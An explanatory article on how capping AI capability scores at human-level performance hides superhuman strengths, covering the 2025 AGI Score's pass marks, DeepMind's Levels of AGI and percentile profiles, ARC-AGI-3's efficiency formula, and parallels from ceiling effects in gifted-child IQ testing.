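# Ceiling effects when AGI scores are capped at human-level performance

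## What does it mean for an AGI score to stop at human level?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle the whole range of thinking that people can. Researchers disagree about how close current systems are, so several groups have proposed numerical measures of progress that use human performance as the reference point. Some of these measures are capped at human level, so a system that far exceeds people gets the same maximum score as one that matches them.

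*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AGI Score from 0 to 100%, with one percentage point for speed at basic arithmetic. A system earns that point if it does at least as well as the average well-educated adult. A system that multiplies numbers about as fast as that adult therefore gets the same point as one that multiplies them a million times faster, and the total score doesn't show the difference.

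The adult in this example is the *human reference*, meaning the person, group or human result against which an evaluator compares a system. Other measures use a median contestant or an expert, so the word "superhuman" has little meaning unless the evaluator specifies the reference. A *cap* is a rule that gives no further credit past a set level. *Headroom* is the part of a scale above the human reference, and a cap placed exactly at the reference leaves none. The AGI Score is a *composite score*, one number made from results in several domains, and the separate domain results form the system's *profile*.

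Profiles matter because AI systems tend to be *jagged*, meaning that, relative to people, they are far stronger in some domains than in others. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) uses the word more strictly, to mean superhuman at some aspects of a task and subhuman at others, compared with the people in its own study.

### The simplest capped composite

Written as a formula, a capped composite can be as short as this:

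S = w₁ · min(1, p₁/h₁) + w₂ · min(1, p₂/h₂) + … + wₙ · min(1, pₙ/hₙ)

Here n is the number of domains. For domain i, pᵢ is the system's performance, hᵢ is the human reference on the same task in the same units, and wᵢ is the weight, or share of the total, that the designer gives the domain. The weights add up to 1. The expression min(1, pᵢ/hᵢ) is the smaller of 1 and pᵢ/hᵢ, so it caps the ratio at 1.

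Suppose a score covers two domains, arithmetic and memory, each with a weight of one half. A system with adult-level arithmetic and half of adult-level memory gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If its arithmetic became a million times faster, it would still get 0.75. Without the cap, it would get 500,000.25, and its poor memory would barely affect the total.

Each extra unit of performance in domain i adds wᵢ/hᵢ to the total until performance reaches the human reference, and nothing after that. The total reaches 1 only when every domain is at or above its reference, so exceptional performance in one domain can add no more than that domain's share of the score and cannot make up for a weakness in another.

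The arithmetic item in the AGI Score is cruder than this formula. It has a *pass mark*, a level at which a system earns full credit and below which it earns none. A system half as fast as the adult gets no credit, whereas the formula would give it half.

Other published rules are more elaborate. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Because fewer moves are better, the fraction is inverted to human moves divided by system moves. Ten members of the public try each game, and the human reference for each level is the upper-median performer among those who finished it. The designers cap the fraction at 1.15 and then square it, so a system that needs 100 moves where the human needed 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%.

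The cap on each level's score is slightly above the human reference, so a system can earn a little extra credit for beating that reference. The maximum for a level is somewhat unclear, because the formula allows 1.15², or about 1.32, while the accompanying explanation gives 115%. Each game's score is also capped at the weighted share of its levels that the system completed. Extra efficiency on one level can therefore make up for inefficiency on another, but no total can exceed 100%.

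### Three ceilings that look alike

A score can stop rising because it is capped, because the test has no harder questions, or because it is a percentile and the system already outperforms everyone in the comparison group. All three produce a flat line on a chart, but each needs a different fix. The multiplication example can be set up to show each of the three causes.

With a cap, the evaluator has timed both systems and knows that one is a million times faster, but the difference disappears when the results are scored. The evaluator can restore it by dropping the cap or publishing the raw times next to the score. Neither requires a new test if the raw results were kept.

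Now suppose the evaluator ignores speed and gives each system twenty multiplications, and both get all twenty right. The raw scores can't show which system is better, because the questions never measured the difference. Only harder questions, such as multiplying longer numbers, or a measure with no maximum, such as speed, would show it. A test can also leave little room above the human level before anyone gets a perfect score. If educated adults average 90%, a perfect score is only 100/90, or about 1.11 times the human average, whatever formula the designer applies afterwards.

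A benchmark is *saturated* when its scores no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also requires the top scores to be close to the highest the benchmark appears to allow. Its definition deliberately excludes human performance, because models can pass human level on a benchmark and still differ measurably. A benchmark's designer has some control over the gap between human level and the point of saturation.

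For the percentile, suppose the evaluator times 1,000 adults and reports the percentage of them that each system beats. A system that beats the fastest adult by a tenth of a second and the one that is a million times faster both get 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a profile that gives this kind of percentage for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. The human sample would be demographically representative adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education.

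One of their illustrations shows an imaginary system that beats the best person in the sample on all ten faculties. They caution that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability, and that the sample's maximum is an awkward standard because its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

Testing more people raises this ceiling only a little, because the best person in a larger sample is only somewhat better. Once a system is better than everyone alive, no sample is large enough. Where performance can be measured in units such as seconds or correct answers, reporting the system's distance from the human reference in those units would remove the ceiling.

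Another approach changes the scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) defines levels by how rare success is in the whole human population. Nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, and about one person in B⁵ succeeds at level 5, where B is a base that the researchers set from human test results. If B were 10, level 5 would mean one person in 100,000, which is much rarer than a sample of 1,000 can show. But this scale has a limit too, because there are only about eight billion people. Any level rarer than one person in eight billion would be an extrapolation.

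The raw results usually show what is causing the ceiling. If systems have different raw results but the same final score, the ceiling comes from the scoring rule or the comparison sample, and an evaluator can rescore the existing results. If the raw results are all perfect, the evaluator needs a harder test to tell the systems apart.

### Ceiling effects in human testing

Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem in people. They call it a *ceiling effect* when differences among high performers disappear because a test or score doesn't go high enough to show them. Gifted children are the standard example, and one widely used IQ test illustrates the separate causes unusually well.

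The test is the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, now in its fifth edition (WISC-V), and it consists of short subtests. A psychologist adds up the child's points on each subtest and uses a table for the child's age to convert the total into a scaled score, which has an average of 10 and a maximum of 19. The psychologist then combines the scaled scores into IQ-type composites with an average of 100. The maximum of 19 doesn't affect most children's scores.

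The original tables capped scores too low for a few children, and in 2019 the test's publisher released a second set that runs up to 28 on the subtests and 210 on the composites. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) explains the new tables and applies them to 108 highly gifted children aged 6 to 16. Only the conversion from answers to scores changed, yet about 43% of the children gained points on the Full Scale IQ, the test's overall score. The highest score on the verbal comprehension composite rose from 155 to 180. The group's average Full Scale IQ rose only from 134.9 to 136.3, so averages alone would barely show how much the old tables concealed at the top.

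The study required children who had reached the maximum on several subtests, and psychologists sent in suitable cases, so the 43% is not a rate for gifted children in general. The lead author also works for the publisher. Still, the study is strong evidence that the old tables hid real differences in points.

The tables also show where rescoring stops working. Similarities, a subtest about what two things have in common, has a maximum of 46 points. A child who has just turned six needs 29 points for a scaled score of 19. The ordinary norms gave a 19 to every total from 29 to 46, while the extended norms spread those totals from 19 to 28. A child of eleven and a half needs 42 points for a 19, and the maximum of 46 is worth 23 at that age. Extending the norms removes the cap that the scoring table put on the younger child's score, but it can't add questions for the older child, who is already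 close to the end of the test.

The comparison sample is also too small to establish the highest scores by counting the children who did worse. The publisher's standard sample contained 2,200 children, of whom only 16 scored 150 or more on any composite. On the bell curve, a Full Scale IQ of 180 or more should occur about once in 20 million children of the same age, so a score that high depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

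The same loss occurs at the bottom of the scale, where psychologists call it a floor effect. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* reports that 57.6% of participants received the lowest possible standard score on a non-verbal reasoning subtest, though only 1% had scored zero points. The conversion to standard scores gave the same result to everyone with 0 to 17 points. Scoring people by their distance from the population norm restored the differences between them.

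When a test has no questions hard enough for the most able students, psychologists use a harder test. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) describes how the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project, uses the SAT with seventh graders. The SAT is a college entrance exam for students several years older, so it has questions that are hard even for a very able twelve-year-old.

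Making a test only slightly harder may not remove its ceiling. *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement* reports on ninth graders who took a version that its developers considered suitable for high-ability students in that grade. Fewer than about 5% got a perfect score on any one test, but those scores still reduced the measured correlations between ability and achievement.

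Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the child's earlier answers, are another option. Schneider and Krüger (2026), in *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, gave 36 mathematically gifted adolescents both the WISC-V and an adaptive battery, the AID 3. They see advantages in adaptive testing for gifted groups, but their results provide little evidence that it reduces ceiling effects. Participants hit the maximum subtest score 31 times on the WISC-V (5.7% of scores) and 36 times on the AID 3 (5.6%). The AID 3 spread each participant's scores over a wider range, though the difference became statistically significant only after the researchers removed one outlier. Both scales end about three standard deviations above the average, so choosing questions adaptively can do little to distinguish between children who already score at that limit.

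The cap matters in practice mainly when a law or company policy uses the score as a *trigger*. A trigger is a measured condition that, once a system meets it, creates an obligation such as a safeguard, a review or a pause. A capped score stops rising in each domain at the cap, even if the system's abilities keep growing.

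## How does the 2025 AGI Score stop counting at the level of an educated adult?

The AGI Score's ceiling comes from the several dozen small items that make up the test. Most of them are worth one or two points, and once a system has passed an item, a better performance earns nothing more. This makes a separate rule capping the total at 100% unnecessary.

### Ten domains and two results

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's results on different tests correlate. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on others, the theory treats those tests as measures of one ability. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, is one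 of the score's 33 authors.

The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which links the AGI Score to the same theory, counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The 16 include smell, touch and several kinds of bodily skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure a system's mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. They arrange the rest into ten domains.

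"A Definition of AGI" gives each domain 10% of the total to reward breadth, and accepts that other weights could be reasonable. It doesn't give extra weight to reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, because it doubts that this pattern holds for AI systems.

They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025:

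| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adapting to new rules | 0 | 7 |
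| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, reasoning about and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
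| Speed | Ten simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Seven of those points came from reasoning, six each from mathematics and audio, and four each from vision and the reading and writing domain. The two models scored the same on speed and on both long-term memory domains.

Nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still took its frontier-model scores from the 2025 table. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the score's authors, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a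 later note attached to the essay, he says that newer models have made him more confident in this forecast, but he gives no new score.

The way the test works may explain the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks, with no fixed dataset or automatic scoring, and they keep two of the reasoning tests private. People have to judge many of the answers, and the paper accepts that different graders could arrive at different totals. Some memory tests require a system to go through 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience before it tries to recall something. The 57% is therefore GPT-5's score in 2025 and a poor guide to what the best systems could do a year later.

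### The pass marks inside the items

The arithmetic item is one of ten in the speed domain, each worth one point. The others include reading, copying text and moving a mouse pointer, and all ten have the same pass mark, the speed of the average well-educated adult. Time a model spends "thinking" before it answers a simple question counts against it. GPT-5 earned its three points for reading, writing and arithmetic. Khoja and Hiscott describe it as much faster than people at all three, but it would have scored the same if it were barely faster.

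For speech recognition, the evaluator uses the word error rate, which is roughly the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A system earns two points for an error rate below 5.83% on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read-aloud audiobooks, and two more for a rate below 12.69% on a harder set. Hendrycks and colleagues give both figures as the human level. GPT-5 earns all four points, and a system that made only one mistake in every thousand words would earn the same score.

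The AGI Score measures induction, the skill of working out a rule from examples, with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which one has to find the missing piece of a pattern. The evaluator presents the puzzles once in words and once as pictures. On each version, a system earns no points if it is below the human median, one point if it reaches the median and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. Two points is the maximum, so a system at the 90th percentile gets the same score as one that outperforms everyone who has ever taken the test.

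GPT-5 got two of these four points. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models of the time did better than most people on puzzles given in words but worse than most on the same puzzles given as pictures. That suggests GPT-5 had reached the ceiling on the verbal version and scored nothing on the visual one, although the published table gives only the total.

The science score is capped differently, by the number of subjects. A system shows proficiency in physics, chemistry or biology by getting the top grade of 5 on the relevant Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Proficiency in one subject earns one point and proficiency in two earns the full two points, so proficiency in the third adds nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues say they cap the score because they are testing for "appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject".

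The same rule applies to social science, which has five subjects to choose from, and history, which has four. A system can earn all six points for the three fields with top grades in six of the twelve subjects. The other rules discard information about how good a system is at something, and this one also discards information about how many things it is good at. For example, a system that knows no biology can tie with one that gets top grades in all three sciences.

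### How a pass mark differs from a smooth cap

A pass mark and the smooth cap min(1, pᵢ/hᵢ) give the same result above the human reference. Below it, the smooth cap gives partial credit, while a pass mark gives none.

The pass mark and a smooth score can differ widely on the item for hallucinations, or invented facts. A system can earn the item's four points only if its hallucination rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions to be answered without looking anything up. Because a lower rate is better, the smooth score would be 4 · min(1, 5/r), where r is the system's rate in percent. A system at 30% would get about 0.7 points, one at 6% would get 3.3 and one at 4% would get 4. With the pass mark, the first two get nothing and the third can get all four. Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's rate at more than 30%, so a successor could cut that rate by four-fifths and still get no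 points on this item.

The scoring for vision has similar gaps. A system gets two of the four points for perception if it is proficient at one of five tasks, such as recognising objects or captioning a video, and all four if it is proficient at all five. Learning the second, third and fourth tasks adds no points. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, it must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. On part of one of them, SPACE, Khoja and Hiscott report that scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, to 70.8% for GPT-5 fifteen months later, a big improvement that earns no points.

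There are two reasons the AGI Score can stay flat while a system improves. The system may still be below the pass mark, so the score will jump once it improves enough, or it may already be past the mark, so further progress adds nothing. The item scores show which reason applies, but the total doesn't.

Deciding whether a system has met a pass mark also takes some judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient, because a system can do well on a dataset without mastering the task behind it. Where they do call a result sufficient, they generally require checks that the system hasn't memorised the answers and still succeeds when the evaluator rewords the questions. But however well a system performs, the grader can't award more than the item's maximum points.

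The pass marks also represent different levels of human ability. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks and under what conditions. For speed, the AGI Score uses the average well-educated adult as its reference. For science, it uses a student with a top exam grade, which Hendrycks and colleagues place at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take the exam. For full marks in induction, it uses someone at the 90th percentile. The 80% pass mark for SPACE may be below the human average, since Khoja and Hiscott give an average of 88.9% on the part they used.

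Few people would score 100%, as the paper acknowledges. A full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, which takes much more than a college degree. In some domains, most clearly mathematics, the ceiling is therefore well above the level of a typical educated adult.

### Mathematics reached its ceiling in 2025

The mathematics domain has five areas, and in each a system gets one point for rudimentary ability and one for proficiency. In arithmetic, rudimentary means calculating with numbers of up to five digits, and proficient means solving simple word problems. In algebra and geometry, the rudimentary level is that of the SAT, and the proficient level is that of MathCounts, an American competition for middle-school students. Probability goes up to undergraduate calculations, such as the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight. Calculus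 goes up to functions of several variables.

Sample math problems for the 2025 AGI Score illustrate the level at which it stops counting. One of the harder algebra problems depends on finding the smallest whole number b above 720 for which a, 720 and b form a geometric sequence, where a is also a whole number. The answer is 768, which makes a equal to 675. A calculus problem asks for the critical points of x³ − 6xy + y² + 6x + 3y − 5, the points where the function is flat in every direction. Setting both partial derivatives to zero gives two, (1, 1.5) and (5, 13.5).

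Many educated adults would struggle with both, but a good first- or second-year university student would not. GPT-4 earned four points in this domain, two for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability. GPT-5 earned all ten, and Hendrycks and colleagues called its mathematical capabilities "exceptional". By then, as Khoja and Hiscott note, the best language models were achieving gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is far harder than anything in the AGI Score.

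In 2026 AI systems advanced to research-level mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematical problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Within days, OpenAI announced that a more capable internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Astra then formalised and verified the proof.

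AI also contributed to other results of this order. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

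A research proof could not add a point to the AGI Score. GPT-5 already had ten out of ten in mathematics, so a system that could do everything GPT-5 could and also solve Navier–Stokes would score the same ten. No other domain offers a point for a research proof either. The nearest item is deduction, where full marks require 86% on a set of logic questions, and GPT-5 already had full marks there too.

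A system with GPT-5's profile would raise its AGI Score more by learning a simple card-sorting task than by proving the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a one-point item in which the system sorts cards by a rule that it has to guess and that changes without warning. A system earns the point by making fewer than 15 errors, subject to the usual checks.

Dropping the cap wouldn't help much in mathematics, because the test doesn't have enough difficult questions. The pass mark for algebra is 90% on the algebra part of MATH, a dataset of competition problems, so a perfect result is only about 1.11 times the pass mark. In geometry the pass mark is 95%, and a perfect result is about 1.05 times that. Rescoring the answers wouldn't measure ability in research mathematics.

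Evaluators can recover more of the information lost on other items. An evaluator who has measured a word error rate of 1% can publish it next to the human rate of 5.83%, just as they can publish arithmetic times. In science, the evaluator may already have results for all three subjects and need only report the third. For Raven's matrices, reporting the raw number of correct answers would help until a system solves every puzzle.

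### What the authors set out to measure

Hendrycks and colleagues present the ceiling as deliberate. They want to measure abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and they expressly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of such people's combined knowledge. Their subject is human-level AI, which they distinguish from economic value and from several other strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. They also acknowledge that AI can exceed the ceiling, writing that current systems are narrower than educated people overall "but far smarter on some specific tasks".

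Khoja and Hiscott apply the same idea when they estimate how far away AGI is. They tell readers to look at where models fall short rather than where they excel, and they skip areas where models already match or exceed people. This leaves out nothing important for their estimate. If AGI means having no weakness relative to an educated adult, models get closer to it only by fixing their weaknesses, so progress in research mathematics doesn't bring them closer.

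This also makes the score fairly resistant to exaggerated claims. Aguilera Briones applied several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform an educated adult on many mental tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The approach behind the AGI Score did not, because it requires a system to do well in all ten domains, not just its best few. The exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so it illustrates how the definitions work rather than testing them.

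The limitations listed in the paper mostly concern what the test misses below the ceiling. The test leaves out some human faculties, its examples are in English and reflect one culture, and its knowledge questions cover only a selection of subjects. The paper also warns of "capability contortions", in which strengths cover up weaknesses. The main example is a model that keeps a huge amount of text in working memory because it can't store anything for the long term. This may look like long-term memory over an afternoon, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't work for tasks that last weeks.

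*A Definition of AGI* gives its strongest warning about the total score. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and the total would hide this kind of amnesia. The paper compares a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which fits badly with a score that adds the parts up. Other ways of combining the ten domains would penalise such a gap more heavily. The paper keeps the sum for convenience and recommends reporting the ten domain scores alongside it.

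### The profile has the same ceiling

The profile is useful for finding weaknesses. It shows GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage, which the 57% total hides. But it can't show strengths above the human reference, because each domain is capped at ten points and the items within it reach their limits even earlier. On a ten-axis chart of the profile, GPT-5 and the model that solved Navier–Stokes would have the same mathematics score.

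In some domains, the cap makes a superhuman strength look like a deficit. GPT-5 is far faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic, but slower at tasks that involve images, sound or a mouse. It scores three out of ten for speed, so a reader who sees only the profile would conclude that it is slow. The score can't rise to reflect its advantage on the faster tasks, so the slower ones determine how the whole domain looks. A successor that read a thousand times faster but was no quicker with a mouse would still score three.

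Khoja and Hiscott credit current models with far more knowledge than any human has, but GPT-5 scores nine out of ten for general knowledge. It earned only one of the two points for culture, which includes recognising well-known people and pieces of music. It scores four out of ten for working memory, although they describe its memory for text as at least comparable to a person's and perhaps far superior. The six missing points are for sound, images and combinations of the two.

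A more detailed profile, with a score for every item, would separate these cases by showing GPT-5's reading speed at the maximum and its pointer speed at zero. But the reading speed score still could not exceed one point out of one.

The GPT-5 profile also shows where the AGI Score can still rise. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 22 are in the three memory domains, seven in speed, six in vision, four in audio, three in reasoning and one in general knowledge, with none in mathematics or in reading and writing. From GPT-5 onwards, a rising AGI Score means that systems are losing their remaining weaknesses, mostly in memory and in handling images and sound. If they improve at tasks they already did better than an educated adult, neither the total nor the profile changes.

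## Where do other measures of general ability put their ceiling?

Several other measures of general ability have higher ceilings than the AGI Score. Some set the ceiling at the best person in a sample, others at the best people alive or at whole teams of experts. They also differ in what they can still show about a system that has reached the ceiling.

### Levels of AGI and the word "superhuman"

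In 2023 Google DeepMind presented Levels of AGI, a framework that rates systems on performance and on generality, meaning whether they are good at one narrow task or at a wide range. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists its six performance levels:

- Level 0, No AI
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
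- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human

These levels show differences that a score of 100% can't. Suppose four systems can multiply, one at the speed of the median skilled adult, one at the 90th percentile, one at the 99th and one faster than any human. If the median skilled adult is at least as fast as the average educated one, all four get the same one point on the AGI Score. Levels of AGI would rate them Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman.

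But the framework has no level above Superhuman, however far a system surpasses people. Its table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) partly reproduces, lists both Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and the Go program AlphaGo as only Virtuoso. Chess programs have kept improving since people lost any real chance of beating them, and the framework has one level for all of that progress.

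A rating for a general system can hide even more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that under this scheme the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time counted only as Emerging AGI. The next level, Competent AGI, means roughly median human ability at most mental tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that the first system to reach that level will already be superhuman at many of those tasks, which the rating wouldn't show. An evaluator could also rate the system on each narrow task, but those ratings end at Superhuman too.

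*From AGI to ASI* sets a higher threshold, counting a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. The paper compares this to the top level in *Levels of AGI*, but the threshold is probably higher, because a large group of experts can usually do more than its best member. A system that barely passes still gets the same label as one that far outperforms every research institute.

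*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also uses groups of experts as the reference for its top level, and it specifies how to measure a system's lead over them. For each family of tasks, the evaluator calculates

m = (q_A − q_H) / σ

where q_A is the average quality of the system's work, q_H is the average quality of the experts' work, and σ is the standard error of the difference. To get σ, the evaluator takes the amount by which the lead typically varies from task to task and divides it by the square root of the number of tasks. The system gets credit for the family if m reaches a threshold, such as 2. One condition for the top level is based on the share of families that earn credit, which can't go above 100%.

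Although m has no maximum, the share depends only on whether m passed the threshold. Even the raw value of m is a poor measure of the size of a lead, because it rises with the number of tasks. Suppose a system leads the experts by 1 point on average and the lead varies by 5 points from task to task. With 25 tasks, σ is 1 and m is 1, so the system gets no credit. With 400 tasks and the same lead, σ is 0.25 and m is 4, which is well past the threshold. An evaluator who wants to show how far ahead a system is should also publish q_A − q_H.

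Evaluators can also use the best existing automated system as the scale's reference instead of experts. That ceiling would rise as AI improves, but scores would no longer compare AI with people.

### The best person in the sample

DeepMind's 2026 framework replaces the fixed levels with the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues would give the system and the people the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks would cover ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The proposed profile has no total score, so a high score for reasoning can't hide a low one for memory.

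A system that scores above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample in each one, and a system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The scale ends just above that, at the score of the best person tested.

The best performer in a sample of 1,000 people is unlikely to be the best in the population. On average, about one in 1,001 people from the same population would do better, or about 100,000 people in a population of 100 million. A system could therefore outperform everyone in the sample and still fall well short of Superhuman in "Levels of AGI".

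Burnell and colleagues call the sample maximum a "somewhat stronger test" than the 99th percentile, but its uncertainty is hard to quantify because it depends on one person. Without the top scorer in a sample of 1,000, the maximum would fall to the second-highest score. The estimate of the 99th percentile would hardly change, because about ten people score above it. That estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

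A common way to estimate uncertainty is to repeatedly draw 1,000 results at random from the existing 1,000, allowing duplicates, and see how much the answer changes. This works well for a median but not for a maximum, because about 63% of the draws include the best person and so give the same answer, and no draw can give a higher one. An evaluator therefore can't use this method to estimate how much better the best person outside the original 1,000 might be.

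The framework allows scores that show how far a system exceeds the best person. In their illustrations, Burnell and colleagues standardise the human scores, which usually means expressing them as distances from the average, and this scale has no fixed top. They also suggest item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from the difficulty of the tasks that a person or system gets right. Its scale has no fixed top either, but the evaluator still needs tasks hard enough that the system fails some of them.

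Burnell and colleagues leave response speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but recommend measuring it for each one. Response times in seconds would still show if a system was faster than the fastest person.

A percentile also requires human results for comparison, and there are none for abilities that people lack. AI systems already have some of these abilities, such as perceiving their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Burnell and colleagues leave them for later versions of the framework.

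The framework came out as a proposal in March 2026, and its example profiles are hypothetical. At the time, several areas still lacked good tests, including metacognition and social cognition.

### How ARC-AGI-3 calculates its score

ARC-AGI-3 has a lower ceiling than either DeepMind framework, and leading models have reached it, so there are results to examine. Its human players, like the systems, see each puzzle game for the first time. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning steps and tool calls don't count.

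ARC Prize calculates the score as follows:

1. For each level that the system finishes, divide the human baseline h by the system's number of actions a, and square the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets (1/2)², or 25%. An unfinished level gets zero.
2. Cap the level's score at 115%.
3. Average the levels of each game, giving more weight to later ones. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. Then cap the game's score at the total weight of the levels that the system finished.
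4. Average the games. The result can't exceed 100%.

The designers square the ratio because they thought 50% was too much credit for taking twice as many actions as a person. In official tests, they stop a system once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The lowest score for a finished level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio before squaring it, which conflicts with the stated maximum of 115%. According to ARC Prize's scoring page, a system "can receive at most 1.15" for a level, so the cap applies after squaring. A system therefore stops earning additional credit on a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, instead of about 13% fewer under the formula.

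The human baseline is also less typical than a median of everyone who tried the level would be, because it covers only the people who finished. ARC Prize accepts a game if two people complete it. Everyone who tried the public game r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 people who tried bp35 did.

Suppose a system plays a game with five levels (real ones have at least six) and uses half as many actions as people on the first four, but twice as many on the last:

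| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | (h/a)² | Score after the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 15 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weighted average is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 85%. It would be 96.5% if the cap were applied before squaring, and 275% with no caps. The system would still get 85% if it used a tenth as many actions as the human on the first four levels.

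If the system failed to finish the last level, its average would be 76.7%, but the cap on the game would reduce that to 66.7%, the combined weight of the four levels it finished. If it matched people on the last level by using 50 actions, its average would be 110%, which the cap would reduce to 100%. It would already score 100% with 59 actions on that level, and no further improvement anywhere in the game could raise its score.

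### Why ARC Prize raised the cap on each level

ARC-AGI-3 capped the score on each level at 100% when it came out in March 2026. ARC Prize raised the cap to 115% in April, after people and AI systems had submitted nearly a million results on the public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that some players beat the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level but still scored below 100% overall, because the old cap kept them from making up for one weak level. The system in the example above would have scored 75% under the old cap. If it had taken 59 actions on the last level, it would have scored about 91% under the old cap and 100% under the new one.

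At the same time, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median one. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible actions, so comparing everyone with a very efficient player partly measured luck. Together the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

The new cap adds no headroom to the total, and it makes a perfect score slightly less demanding than ARC Prize describes. ARC Prize defines 100% as being at least as efficient as the median human on every level, but as the example shows, a system can now take 59 actions where the baseline is 50 and still get 100%.

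### What the scores show now that models have reached 100%

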